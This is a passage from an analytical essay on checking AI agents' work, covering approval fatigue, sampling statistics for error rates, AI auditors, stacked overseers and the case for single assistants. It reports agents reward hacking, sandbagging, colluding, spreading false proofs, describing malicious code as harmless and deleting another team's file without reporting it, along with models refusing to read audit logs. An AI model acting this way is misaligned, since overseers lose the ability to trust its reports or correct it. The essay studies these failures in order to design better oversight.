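This evidence makes the concern plausible, but much of it is indirect. An observational study cannot rule out other causes, and brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of how well someone reviews an agent's work. None of the four findings shows how many of an agent's errors a person still catches after months of approving its actions.

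People may also have good reasons to check less. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Someone who skims a harmless change has more attention left for checking a payment. But others had reduced their oversight without noticing it at the time, so they could not correct for it. One felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

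Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed it. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions. If they count every approval as a success, training may favour whatever tired users approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next version would then be harder to oversee, without anyone intending it.

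The proposed remedies aim to use reviewers' attention sparingly and keep their skills in practice. A system can run automatic checks first, then group related actions for review. It can ask reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. Employers can schedule breaks, move people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They can also plant known errors in the agent's output, as airports do when they add images of weapons to baggage inspectors' X-ray screens. A reviewer who misses a planted error may need a rest or more training.

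These measures have drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and employers could use records of how long each review takes to judge people's performance. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that authorising a plan while it is under way requires more of a person than judging a web page.

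The receipts example already follows some of this advice. The person in the finance office saw only row 16. If the system had asked them to approve all 200 rows, they might have approved row 16 with the rest.

### Measuring how often a checker is wrong

Planted errors can also be used to test AI checkers, and they give the owner a number to base a decision on. The owner can also recheck a random sample of approved work. If 1% of the approved rows were wrong, a sample of n rows would contain no errors with probability 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at 299 rows. So if the finance office rechecks 299 randomly chosen rows and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the approved rows are wrong. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need to recheck 2,995 rows and find no errors. A person still does the final check, but only has to read the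 sample.

The number is only as reliable as the recheck, and some work is hard to recheck. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in August 2026, when it investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of sub-agents. The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

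METR is unusually open about how far it trusted the result. The investigators tried to check the agents' findings by hand, but transcript snippets made little sense out of context, and the agents' reports were long and hard to follow and often failed to highlight what mattered most. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there are other errors it never found.

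The analyst agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious code change as something harmless, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case. Instead of correcting the error, it suggested that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

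METR could not rule out deliberate deception either. The analysts ran on the same model as some of the agents under investigation, and those agents had knowingly worked together on things they were not supposed to do. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected any.

METR could measure errors for some questions. It tested its method for reconstructing the times of events against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. To check how complete its transcripts were, it picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. It had no comparable test for its accounts of what agents were thinking. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but no team of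 people could have read this much in the time available.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) took up the question that METR's report had left open. They tested whether several models could find the misbehaviour that people had labelled in an earlier METR collection of agent transcripts. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating for a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do). Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to read the logs with the original prompt, which is a practical problem for anyone replacing one checker with another.

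Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not look suitable when it is important to catch nearly every case. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve sandbagging. The auditor catches 80 of them and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 runs, or 495. Someone then has to review 575 flagged runs, of which only 14% are real cases. Making the auditor stricter would catch some of the 20 it missed but add many more false alarms.

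To estimate how common the behaviour is, nobody has to know which flags are correct. If the auditor flags a share f of all runs, the true share is

estimated share = (f − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of runs (f), and the formula gives the right answer, 1%. But when the behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If the real rate is 4% instead of 5%, the auditor flags only 4.76% of runs, and the formula gives a negative share. If 20% of runs involve sandbagging, the same error lowers the estimate only to about 19%. So the auditors are better at tracking common problems than at estimating how often a rare and serious one occurs.

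The rates may also differ outside the test. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, and the researchers then removed those instructions from the models' recorded reasoning. An agent that hides its abilities without being told to might leave different traces. Because people wrote the labels, Hall and Thompson's figures measure how well the auditors agree with human reviewers, who can be wrong.

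### How a mistaken approval spreads

A measured error rate is useful only while the workers behave as they did when it was measured. In teams of agents, a checker's mistake can change that behaviour. In the DeepMind experiment, the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for useful techniques found prover-theta's trick. The agents had genuinely solved 37 problems by then, and they "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak.

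A mistaken approval can do much more harm than the single bad item counted in the calculations so far if other workers see it and learn what the checker will accept. Suppose a checker misses one cheat in five. If 100 agents each do one task and cheat 2% of the time, on average 0.4 cheats get past it. If seeing an accepted cheat raises the cheating rate to 40%, the average rises to eight, which is 20 times as many, even though the checker still misses one in five.

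Designers should therefore consider which workers can see one another's work. In the receipts example, no worker needs to see another's batch. Workers on a shared software project do need to read each other's code, so the system also needs a way to withdraw mistaken approvals.

In the DeepMind experiment, many agents noticed the trick, and about 24% objected, according to tbreak. They audited the false proofs, warned others, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, but they had no tools to stop the trick from spreading. A checker that accepts objections from other workers and can withdraw an approval would have had plenty of warning.

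The Next Web reports that only 14% of the DeepMind agents cheated, and some of the others never became aware of the trick. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes, in discussing the OpenAI incident, that it is still unclear how strongly agents influence one another. The agents in that incident probably found one another only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easier to influence than other agents.

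Honest mistakes can spread in a similar way when later work builds on approved work. OpenAI's sign error was in one manuscript, but three had to be withdrawn. Whoever runs such a system needs a record of which work depends on which, so that withdrawing one approval triggers a new check of everything built on that work.

### Stacks of overseers

Researchers have proposed a longer chain for models that are too capable for people to check directly. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this goes well, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every level has to succeed, because a bad model that gets through becomes the next overseer, whereas when several checkers review the same piece of work, only one of them needs to catch an error.

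Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated when such a stack works. They treat each level as a game between a guard, which tries to keep control, and an opponent, which tries to escape it. Both have Elo ratings, as chess players do. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, then

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and a guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. These ratings measure skill at one particular game, and in the model they depend on general ability in three phases. Below some threshold, more ability makes no difference. Above it, the rating rises linearly with ability until there is nothing left to improve, and then it levels off. The slope can differ between guard and opponent, so a rise in general ability may favour one side.

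For a stack, Engels and colleagues divide the gap in general ability between the first guard and the final opponent into equal steps, and multiply the guard's chances at all the levels. Suppose the gap is 800 points, skill rises point for point with general ability on both sides, and the task favours the guard by 400 points when both are equally able. The results are:

| Levels | Chance of success at each level | Chance that every level succeeds |
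|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps between levels make each level safer, but each added level is another chance to fail, so there is an optimal number of levels. Adding levels helps only because the task favours the guard. Without the guard's 400-point advantage, a single level succeeds 1% of the time and two levels do slightly worse. Designers therefore have a reason to look for tasks in which finding a problem is easier than hiding one before they add levels.

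Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes by having language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the guard looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping. With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of levels, the estimated chance of success was 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate. The Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. The chances were generally lower for larger gaps.

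These numbers are rough. The researchers played only single levels and calculated the results for stacks by assuming that the levels are independent. In practice, a failure at one level could make failure at the next more or less likely. They also told the opponents to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive in training may behave differently. The hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. The scores for general ability came from a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots' answers, so they partly measure which style people prefer.

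The games also involve an opponent that is trying to win. The low success rates therefore apply to a checker whose worker has learned, from its training or its teammates, that it can gain by getting bad work approved. They are weak evidence of how well a checker finds ordinary mistakes, such as a misread hotel bill, because the worker isn't trying to hide those.

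## Does checking a model mean distrusting it?

The checker in the receipts example looks for accidental mistakes, while the guards in Engels and colleagues' games look for sabotage. In either case, a critic could ask why an owner who trusted the model would use a checker. The answer depends on what the owner doubts, and partly on what we mean by trust.

### What an owner might doubt

Distrusting a model could mean doubting its competence, since it may misread a faded receipt even when it follows its instructions closely. It could also mean doubting its motives, by suspecting that it is pursuing something other than the task, such as getting past the checker. Or the owner may have no particular doubt about this model but be unwilling to rely on anyone's unchecked work when a mistake would be very expensive.

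These reasons call for different checks. If the owner doubts the worker's competence, the worker can help by pointing out receipts it found hard to read, and its notes may show where it guessed. If the owner doubts the worker's motives, those notes may be deceptive. The checker then needs evidence that the worker did not produce and cannot alter, such as a log on a separate system. The owner also has reason to limit what the worker can do. Some researchers design oversight specifically for models that might work against their users. If the owner is worried about the stakes, the check should depend on the action, whoever performs it. For example, any payment above €10,000 might need a second approval.

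The reason for a check also affects what would make it unnecessary. A long record of correct work reduces doubt about a worker's competence, but it does less to remove doubt about motives, because a worker that wanted to deceive would have reason to behave well while someone was watching. If the check is there because the stakes are high, a way to undo the action may help more than a good record. For example, the office can be less strict about who approves large payments if the bank holds them for a day.

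### The argument from cost

One can argue that every check expresses distrust. A check takes time or money, so adding one is rational only if the work might be wrong. On this view, anyone who adds a check expects the worker to fail, and to fail often if they add several layers.

The claim about cost is nearly always true, although Zhang and colleagues found that reminding coding agents to check their work made some jobs cheaper overall. The weak point is the move from "might be wrong" to "expects it to fail". Let p be the chance that a piece of work contains an error, r the checker's recall, L the loss from an error that gets through and c the cost of the check. If we ignore false alarms, the check pays for itself when

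p × r × L > c

Suppose a check costs €1 and catches 80% of errors. If an error costs €50, the check is worthwhile only when more than 2.5% of the work is wrong. If an error costs €20,000, the check is worthwhile when more than one payment in 16,000 is wrong. An owner who believes that the worker gets 9,999 payments out of 10,000 right should still pay for it. An observer can infer only that the owner puts the error rate above one in 16,000, which is compatible with trusting the worker.

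Several layers can be compatible with a high opinion too. If the worker gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and the layers fail independently, the first leaves an error in one payment in 5,000, so a second is still worth its price. The second leaves one in 25,000, and a third would cost more than it saves. (A checker that also rejects correct payments is worth less than this, especially when the worker is very good.)

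When the stakes are this high, a good record is rarely enough to show that the worker is reliable enough. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 16,000, the owner would need about 48,000 checked payments without a single error. Until then, the owner may not know how good the worker is, which is different from thinking it is bad.

The amount of work also matters. A worker that reads 99.9% of receipts correctly will still make at least one mistake in 18% of its 200-row reports, so its owner can expect regular errors and still consider it excellent.

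Some checks serve purposes besides catching errors. A tax inspector who has never seen the system may want evidence that someone compared the rows with the receipts. A company may want a named person to approve each report so it is clear who is responsible. Findings can show a developer which kinds of receipt cause problems. When these benefits alone are worth more than c, the check makes sense even if the owner is certain the work is correct.

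An inspector wants evidence because some companies' books are wrong and it's hard to tell which. The doubt is the inspector's, and it concerns companies in general. Likewise, feedback is most useful when there is something to improve. So checking usually does assume that failure is possible, at least from somebody's point of view. But it doesn't follow that the owner has a low opinion of this particular worker, let alone suspects its motives.

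### Trust and reliance

Philosophers who write about trust often start from the work of Annette Baier. Her *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) begins with the observation that we can't guard everything we care about. Someone with a stamp collection can't always watch it, so they must sometimes leave it with others, presumably people they trust.

Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance, holding that we can rely on objects but trust only people. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the difference with a colleague who walks past your door at 11:55 every day. If you use this as your signal to go and teach, you rely on the colleague. If they don't come one day, you may be disappointed, but you have no grounds for complaint. But if they had promised to knock and forgot, you could feel betrayed, because you had trusted them.

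In the later lecture *Trust*, Baier describes trust as including a usually implicit belief in the other's "goodwill and competence". Doubt about either would undermine trust in this sense. But a company can require two signatures on large payments without doubting the goodwill or competence of either accountant.

If a language model has no goodwill to offer, nobody can trust it in Baier's sense, and checking it is more like testing a bridge than questioning a friend's word. Later philosophers have loosened the goodwill requirement. Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's example of a patient who trusts a doctor for being professional, without expecting goodwill. Karen Jones asks whether the trusted person treats being counted on as a reason to act. For Katherine Hawley, trusting someone means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. It is unclear how well any of these accounts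 fits an AI agent. An agent can write that it will open all twenty files, but it is debatable whether that is a commitment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be unwarranted because the conditions for it do not exist. If those conditions do not exist for models, even an owner who leaves a model unchecked is only relying on it without precautions, not trusting it.

### Trust as not questioning

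Nguyen describes another form of trust, which can apply to objects as well as people. We trust something in this sense when we rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will work. We usually walk without thinking about the ground. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, we test each step. We may still put our weight on the ground, but we no longer trust it. Nguyen writes that "the lack of trust is shown in the very process of active investigation".

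On this definition, the critic is right, because checking a worker suspends trust in it even if every check finds the work correct. But this kind of trust has nothing to do with the owner's opinion of the worker's abilities or motives. Someone can question a source every time they use it, always get a good answer, and think highly of the source.

Nguyen also treats trust as a general disposition not to question, which comes in degrees. A finance office that rechecks a random 299 rows out of 10,000 leaves 97% of them unquestioned. Trust can also follow from questioning. A climber can inspect an old rope carefully in the morning and then climb all day without thinking about it. Similarly, a team can test a model thoroughly before using it and then accept most of its work.

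A check can also move this trust from the worker to the system. The manager who receives the finished expense report may still question the worker, but pay the total without a second look because the rows have passed a check. Nguyen argues that people must often trust in this way, because nobody can question everything. But they may trust something that doesn't deserve it, as did the developers who assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests. Approval fatigue can also make people stop questioning, even if they never decided to trust anything.

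Nguyen does not claim that this is the only real form of trust, so whether a check expresses distrust depends partly on the definition of trust. A check always involves some questioning, but it need not involve a bad opinion of the model.

### Four familiar checks

In double-entry bookkeeping, a bookkeeper records every transaction as a debit in one account and a credit in another, and the two sides must have equal totals. People use this method even for their own books, so using it hardly implies suspicion of somebody else. A check for slips can also be narrow. If the bookkeeper enters a €118 hotel bill as €1,180 on both sides, the totals still agree, and an embezzler can make false entries balance too.

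On an airliner, one pilot usually flies while the other monitors, and they can swap roles for the next flight. This applies to new captains and those with decades of experience. Monitoring protects against mistakes and against sudden illness, which would be nobody's fault. Pilots are monitored mainly because the stakes are high, and since each monitors the other in turn, neither has much reason to take it personally.

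Random audits are closer to distrust. Suppose a taxpayer could gain €1,000 by cheating and would lose €30,000 if an audit exposed it. If the tax office audits 5% of returns and always detects cheating, the expected loss is €1,500, so cheating doesn't pay. Auditing as a deterrent makes sense only if some people would cheat without it. But the doubt is about taxpayers in general, and being selected at random doesn't mean being suspected. Random checks on AI workers deter misconduct only if detection has consequences that influence what the model does, but they can measure how often the work is wrong either way.

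A worker can also ask for a review. In the receipts example, the worker guessed the amount in row 16. If it had marked the receipt as unreadable and asked for help, the owner would have had more reason to rely on its other rows. Such a request suggests that the worker has good judgement, not that the owner distrusts it. But it can't replace other checks. The worker would not have asked about the hotel bill, because it didn't know it had misread the bill, and a worker with something to hide would not ask at all.

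### Can checking make a worker do worse?

A person may react badly to control even if the owner means no offence. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this with pairs of students, one acting as employer and the other as employee. The employee had 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the employer received two points for each one given up. The employer could first require a minimum or leave the employee free to choose.

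When the employer could require at least 10 points, employees gave an average of 17.5 under the requirement and 23 without it. When the minimum was 5, the averages were about 12 and 25. With a minimum of 20, the averages were close, because the requirement raised the lowest contributions enough to make up for the lost goodwill. Many employees said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust. They gave more when the experimenters imposed the same minimum on everyone than when the employer chose it, which suggests that they minded the employer's decision more than the limit.

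Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment several times in *Hidden costs of control* (2012) and again found that control discouraged some people, but usually not enough to cancel its benefits. Setting a required minimum also differs from reviewing finished work, so the experiments show that control can reduce effort, but not that checking usually does.

There is no obvious reason to expect the same reaction from a language model. A model without memory of earlier sessions can't react to checks made in them. But a message about a check in the current session becomes part of the model's context and can change what it does. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, automatic false rejections raised success rates by about six points on average. That is closer to the opposite of Falk and Kosfeld's result, though the experiment measured success rather than effort.

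*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running six leading models. When agents learned that the system would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. An agent that knows exactly what a check covers may try to pass the check instead of doing the task, though this figure alone doesn't show how many would have cheated without that knowledge.

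Vaid also tested whether a rejection discourages other agents. Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat if it was labeled as accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The rejection seems to have reduced cheating, but these agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, so seeing a rejected cheat apparently still made them more likely to cheat.

Researchers could run a closer counterpart to Falk and Kosfeld's experiment by giving two groups of agents the same task and telling only one group that a checker will review the result. They should also compare work the checker can't see, because a check might improve the visible work at the expense of the rest.

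### What builders say

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has compared models with powerful employees. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he proposes that companies treat models as insider risks, not because they are "necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies already manage this risk with people by verifying who they are, limiting what they can access and keeping a record of what they do.

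This comparison combines several kinds of doubt. A model may make mistakes because it lacks competence. It may also be compromised, which involves bad motives, but these may be an attacker's rather than the model's. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Access to important systems increases the harm that either problem could cause. A company could therefore be sure that a model has no harmful aims of its own and still have a reason to restrict it.

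Nadella wants models to test and verify each other, and doesn't want any model to be solely responsible for verifying its own work. But if one opaque model watches another, people may understand neither. The controls on what a model can access and do should therefore be outside the model, where it can't change them. He also tells designers to assume from the start that a model is compromised, and concludes that the most trustworthy system is the one that "enables us to trust the model the least".

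Checking a model is a deliberate refusal to trust it, in Nguyen's sense, but it isn't an accusation. Architects put fire doors in buildings without believing that the buildings will burn down. The comparison with employees is imperfect because a model has no salary, reputation or legal duty to think about. But a company can record every action a model takes and rerun the same task many times, which few employees would accept.

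Microsoft's earlier article, *Beware of double agents* (2025), is friendlier in tone. It warns that some agents may become double agents, but predicts that successful organisations will treat AI as "a teammate, not a threat". The two positions are compatible if controls are as routine as having a second pilot. Microsoft sells security software, so both texts support its business.

Anthropic has described the parts of a harness as assumptions about what a model can't do on its own, which expresses doubt about the model's competence. The checks that companies run show their doubts better than general statements like this. Anthropic's Code Review looks for bugs, while the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex can refuse a dangerous action. A company can doubt both a model's competence and the safety of its actions.

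### Evidence about a particular model

Doubt about a model's conduct can rest on test results rather than a general suspicion of AI. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Rates at the high end included 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

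Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, and didn't report it. A careless person might have done the same, so the test doesn't reveal a model's motives. The owner of a system can still act on the rates of cheating, because the other team loses its file whatever the motive.

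These rates should affect how an owner interprets a check. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, roughly the rates that Hall and Thompson's best auditors achieved for sandbagging. For 1,000 runs by each model, the results would be:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 8 | 628 |
| Runs the auditor flags | 56 | 521 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 11% | 96% |
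| Cheating the auditor misses | about 2 | about 126 |

With the first model, most flags are false alarms, so a person should check the evidence before rejecting anything. With the second, nearly every flag is right, but so much cheating gets through that the owner would do better to switch models than to add another checker.

Cheating rates can differ between models from the same developer. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so an owner who switches models needs new figures. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but uncertainty of that size could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Rates may also differ on an owner's own tasks, which may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than the scenarios Gray Swan wrote. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests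 itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating can also distort estimates of competence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the task or its surroundings. A record of successes is therefore good evidence of skill only if someone has checked how the model achieved them.

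## What is the case for one capable assistant instead?

Checkers and orchestrators add structure around a model. A rival vision leaves most of that structure out. In this vision, the finance office hands all 200 receipts to one assistant, which reads them, notices the shared taxi and returns a finished report. The vision combines three claims:

- One agent should hold the whole context, because an agent that sees only part of a job will make choices that don't fit the rest.
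- One agent should be answerable for the result, so the user knows where to ask for the work and where to complain about it.
- Competence should come from the model and not from the structure around it, so developers should work on better models rather than better teams.

A reader can accept one claim and reject the others. For example, an orchestrator can be responsible for a team's work without having read all of it, and an assistant that has the whole context may still depend on an elaborate harness.

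### What the laboratories are aiming for

Google makes the claim about competence most clearly. In May 2025, its *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* described plans to extend Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model at the time, into a "world model" that can make plans and imagine new experiences. The Decoder reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants the assistant to work across devices and manage daily life.

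OpenAI's statements focus more on context. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that ChatGPT would become a "true personal super-assistant". According to The Decoder, this assistant would understand goals, store context and help without being asked. An internal strategy document quoted in BGR's *Leaked Document Reveals ChatGPT's Plans To Build A 'Super-Assistant'* describes an assistant that "knows you" and helps with any task a smart, trustworthy person with a computer could do.

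This context is mostly about the user, such as their preferences and past requests. It differs from the context of a task, which includes every decision made along the way. An assistant can remember your allergies and still have another agent book the restaurant. *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet* predicts that OpenAI's planned "super app" will have advanced memory and may file expense reports before they are due. The app will run largely on Codex, which can already have a separate agent review risky actions. So the user may see one assistant while several agents work in the background.

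None of these statements settles who is responsible for the result, though Kent Beck's *Genie Lessons*, which argues from the user's side, comes closest. Beck, a programmer, thinks swarms of coding agents often leave the engineer to coordinate them. Users would rather describe the result they want and hear whether it is feasible and what it would cost. This is a good argument for a single point of contact, but an orchestrator could be that contact. Beck himself prefers tools that let people work together in real time, not a lone assistant.

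### Why parts made separately may not fit

The fullest argument for keeping a task's context together comes from Cognition, Devin's developer. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines agents building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One agent is assigned the moving background with the pipes, but misunderstands and starts on a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another is assigned the bird and makes one that moves nothing like the bird in the game. A third agent then has to combine the two.

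Giving both agents the user's original request does not fully solve this. In real use, the request usually develops over a conversation, and the orchestrator may have read several files before deciding how to split the work. Any detail in the conversation or the files could change what a subtask means. Yan's first principle is therefore to share context, including the full record of what other agents did and not just their messages.

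Even if both agents understand the task perfectly, they can't see each other's work in progress, so one may draw in blocky pixels and the other in smooth cartoon lines without either disobeying an instruction. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results. An agent that draws a pipe, for example, also chooses its colour, scale and style, even if its instructions don't mention them.

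Such conflicts become likely when the work involves many unstated choices. If two parts depend on 20 of these choices, and the agents have an independent 95% chance of matching on each, they will match on all 20 only 36% of the time. More skilful agents may not help, because both drawing styles can be good. Each part would pass a check on its own, so the mismatch would show up only in a check of the assembled game, and somebody would then have to redraw the bird or the background. A single agent can look at the pipes it has already drawn when it draws the bird.

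The receipts involve far fewer unstated choices. Workers might use different days' exchange rates to convert a taxi fare in dollars, but the orchestrator can specify the day in one line of instructions. The argument for a single assistant is therefore strongest when work has to be consistent in ways nobody can list beforehand. Fortune (2025) reported that Google researchers found a coordinated team did much better than a single agent on financial analysis.

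Yan recommends ruling out by default any design that breaks either principle, and starting with one agent that does the whole task in a single continuous context. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had a similarly cautious design in June 2025. Its helper agents usually answered questions rather than writing code, and the main agent never worked in parallel with them. This kept the helpers' searches out of the main agent's context without creating a second set of decisions.

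The Flappy Bird case is hypothetical, and Yan gives no measurements. The history of coding tools is better evidence. In 2024, many of these tools used a large model to describe a change in words and a small model to rewrite the file. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous. By mid-2025, a single model more often did both jobs. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compares splitting a task to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on.

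Very long tasks are a problem for this design because the record of the work eventually outgrows the model's context. Cognition's answer was to have another model compress the history into key details, events and decisions, which Yan says is hard to get right. Kellogg (2025) objects in *The Case Against Multi-Agents* that this already makes the system multi-agent. A model that only writes summaries is not an agent in the usual sense, since it doesn't use tools to pursue a goal. But the main agent then has to continue from the summary, which can omit an important decision just as a message between agents can.

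Yan did not expect the advice to last forever. Engineers whose changes conflict can talk until they agree, but agents in 2025 could not do this reliably. Yan thought agents would learn to share context with each other as they got better at communicating with people.

### One writer and several advisers

Ten months later, Yan reported that some multi-agent systems were working. Cognition's largest customers had increased their use of Devin about eightfold in six months, and some users had written scripts for Devins to manage other Devins. Yan still advised against letting many agents write in parallel. The successful designs mostly kept one agent writing and added others that "contribute intelligence rather than actions".

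One of these agents is the reviewer with a fresh context. The principle of sharing context doesn't apply to it, because that principle is for agents whose work has to fit together. A reviewer produces only findings, so it can't add a second drawing style to the game.

Another option is what Cognition calls a "smart friend", a stronger model that the writing agent can consult when a task gets difficult. This could make expensive models affordable, because a cheaper model does most of the work. Cognition tried it with its own fast model, SWE-1.5, consulting Anthropic's stronger Sonnet 4.5. The results were disappointing because SWE-1.5 was poor at recognising when it needed help and what to ask.

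It helped to require the writer to consult the adviser at least once, pass on its whole context and ask a broad question such as "what should I do?" If the writer had never opened an important file, the best advice was to read the file and ask again, but advisers tended to guess its contents. The arrangement worked better between two strong models. Cognition has used Claude and GPT together in this way, with each helping on the kinds of work it does best, such as debugging or writing tests. Yan reports "real gains" in the trickiest cases but gives no figures.

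For larger jobs, such as a feature that takes ten code changes, a manager Devin can divide the work among child Devins. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions, even when they had little information about the code. They also wrote as if the children had all the same information they did. A child that found something important to the others did not pass it on unless Cognition had set it up to do so. Yan calls looser swarms, in which agents negotiate freely, "mostly a distraction". Well-known demonstrations in which many agents built a web browser or a compiler had a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

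Pairing one writer with a separate reviewer is a middle position that keeps some advantages of a single assistant. The writer holds the user's instructions and the decisions made so far, and it chooses which of the reviewer's findings to act on. This keeps the work coherent and makes it fairly clear which agent produced the result. But some of the system's competence comes from separating writing and review, since the same model finds bugs in a fresh context that it missed while writing. A manager that delegates the writing to other agents is further from a single assistant, because each piece of the project has a different writer.

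The position also weakens oversight, because a reviewer without a veto protects less against a writer that tries to get bad work accepted.

### Many services or one agent?

Researchers debated a similar choice before today's agents existed. Many pictured advanced AI as a single agent that would pursue goals in the world and improve itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that it could instead consist of many services, each performing a bounded task with limited resources.

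Drexler assumes that people value AI for the tasks it does, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. No single task needs every skill. New tasks will keep appearing, but developing a new service is also a task, and other services can perform it. If this is right, services can together do whatever a general agent could, and there is little practical reason to build one.

A bounded service can still have broad knowledge. A translation service, for example, benefits from knowledge of chemistry, history and sport, even though it only translates text. Users also don't have to deal with hundreds of services themselves. One service can coordinate the rest, so smoothly that users might think they were talking to a single assistant.

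Dividing AI into services also makes it easier to check. Several services can propose solutions, others can criticise them, and a third group can try to break the winning design. Critics are useful only if they don't collude with the services they judge. Drexler argues that collusion is fragile when many participants with different histories and aims can't observe each other's decisions, and one honest critic can expose the scheme. For example, if each of ten independent critics had a 70% chance of going along with a deception, all ten would do so about 3% of the time.

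Checking again depends on the agents being independent, and similar models can miss the same error without colluding. Adding more agents doesn't by itself prevent collusion either. Drexler's list of conditions that make collusion easier includes objectors who can't stop a scheme and actions that everyone can observe. Both were present in the Google DeepMind experiment, where the agents that objected to the false proofs couldn't stop them, and agents could see which proofs the grader had accepted.

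Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first posted in 2016, argues that AI systems that act for themselves will prevail over tools. A tool gives people information and leaves the action to them, as a route planner does. The essay compares tools with agents, rather than one agent with many, and lists Drexler's report as a contrary view.

The economic argument is that people slow the system down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can at most double the system's speed. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, human players once contributed a lot. Gwern writes that from around 2007, their mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

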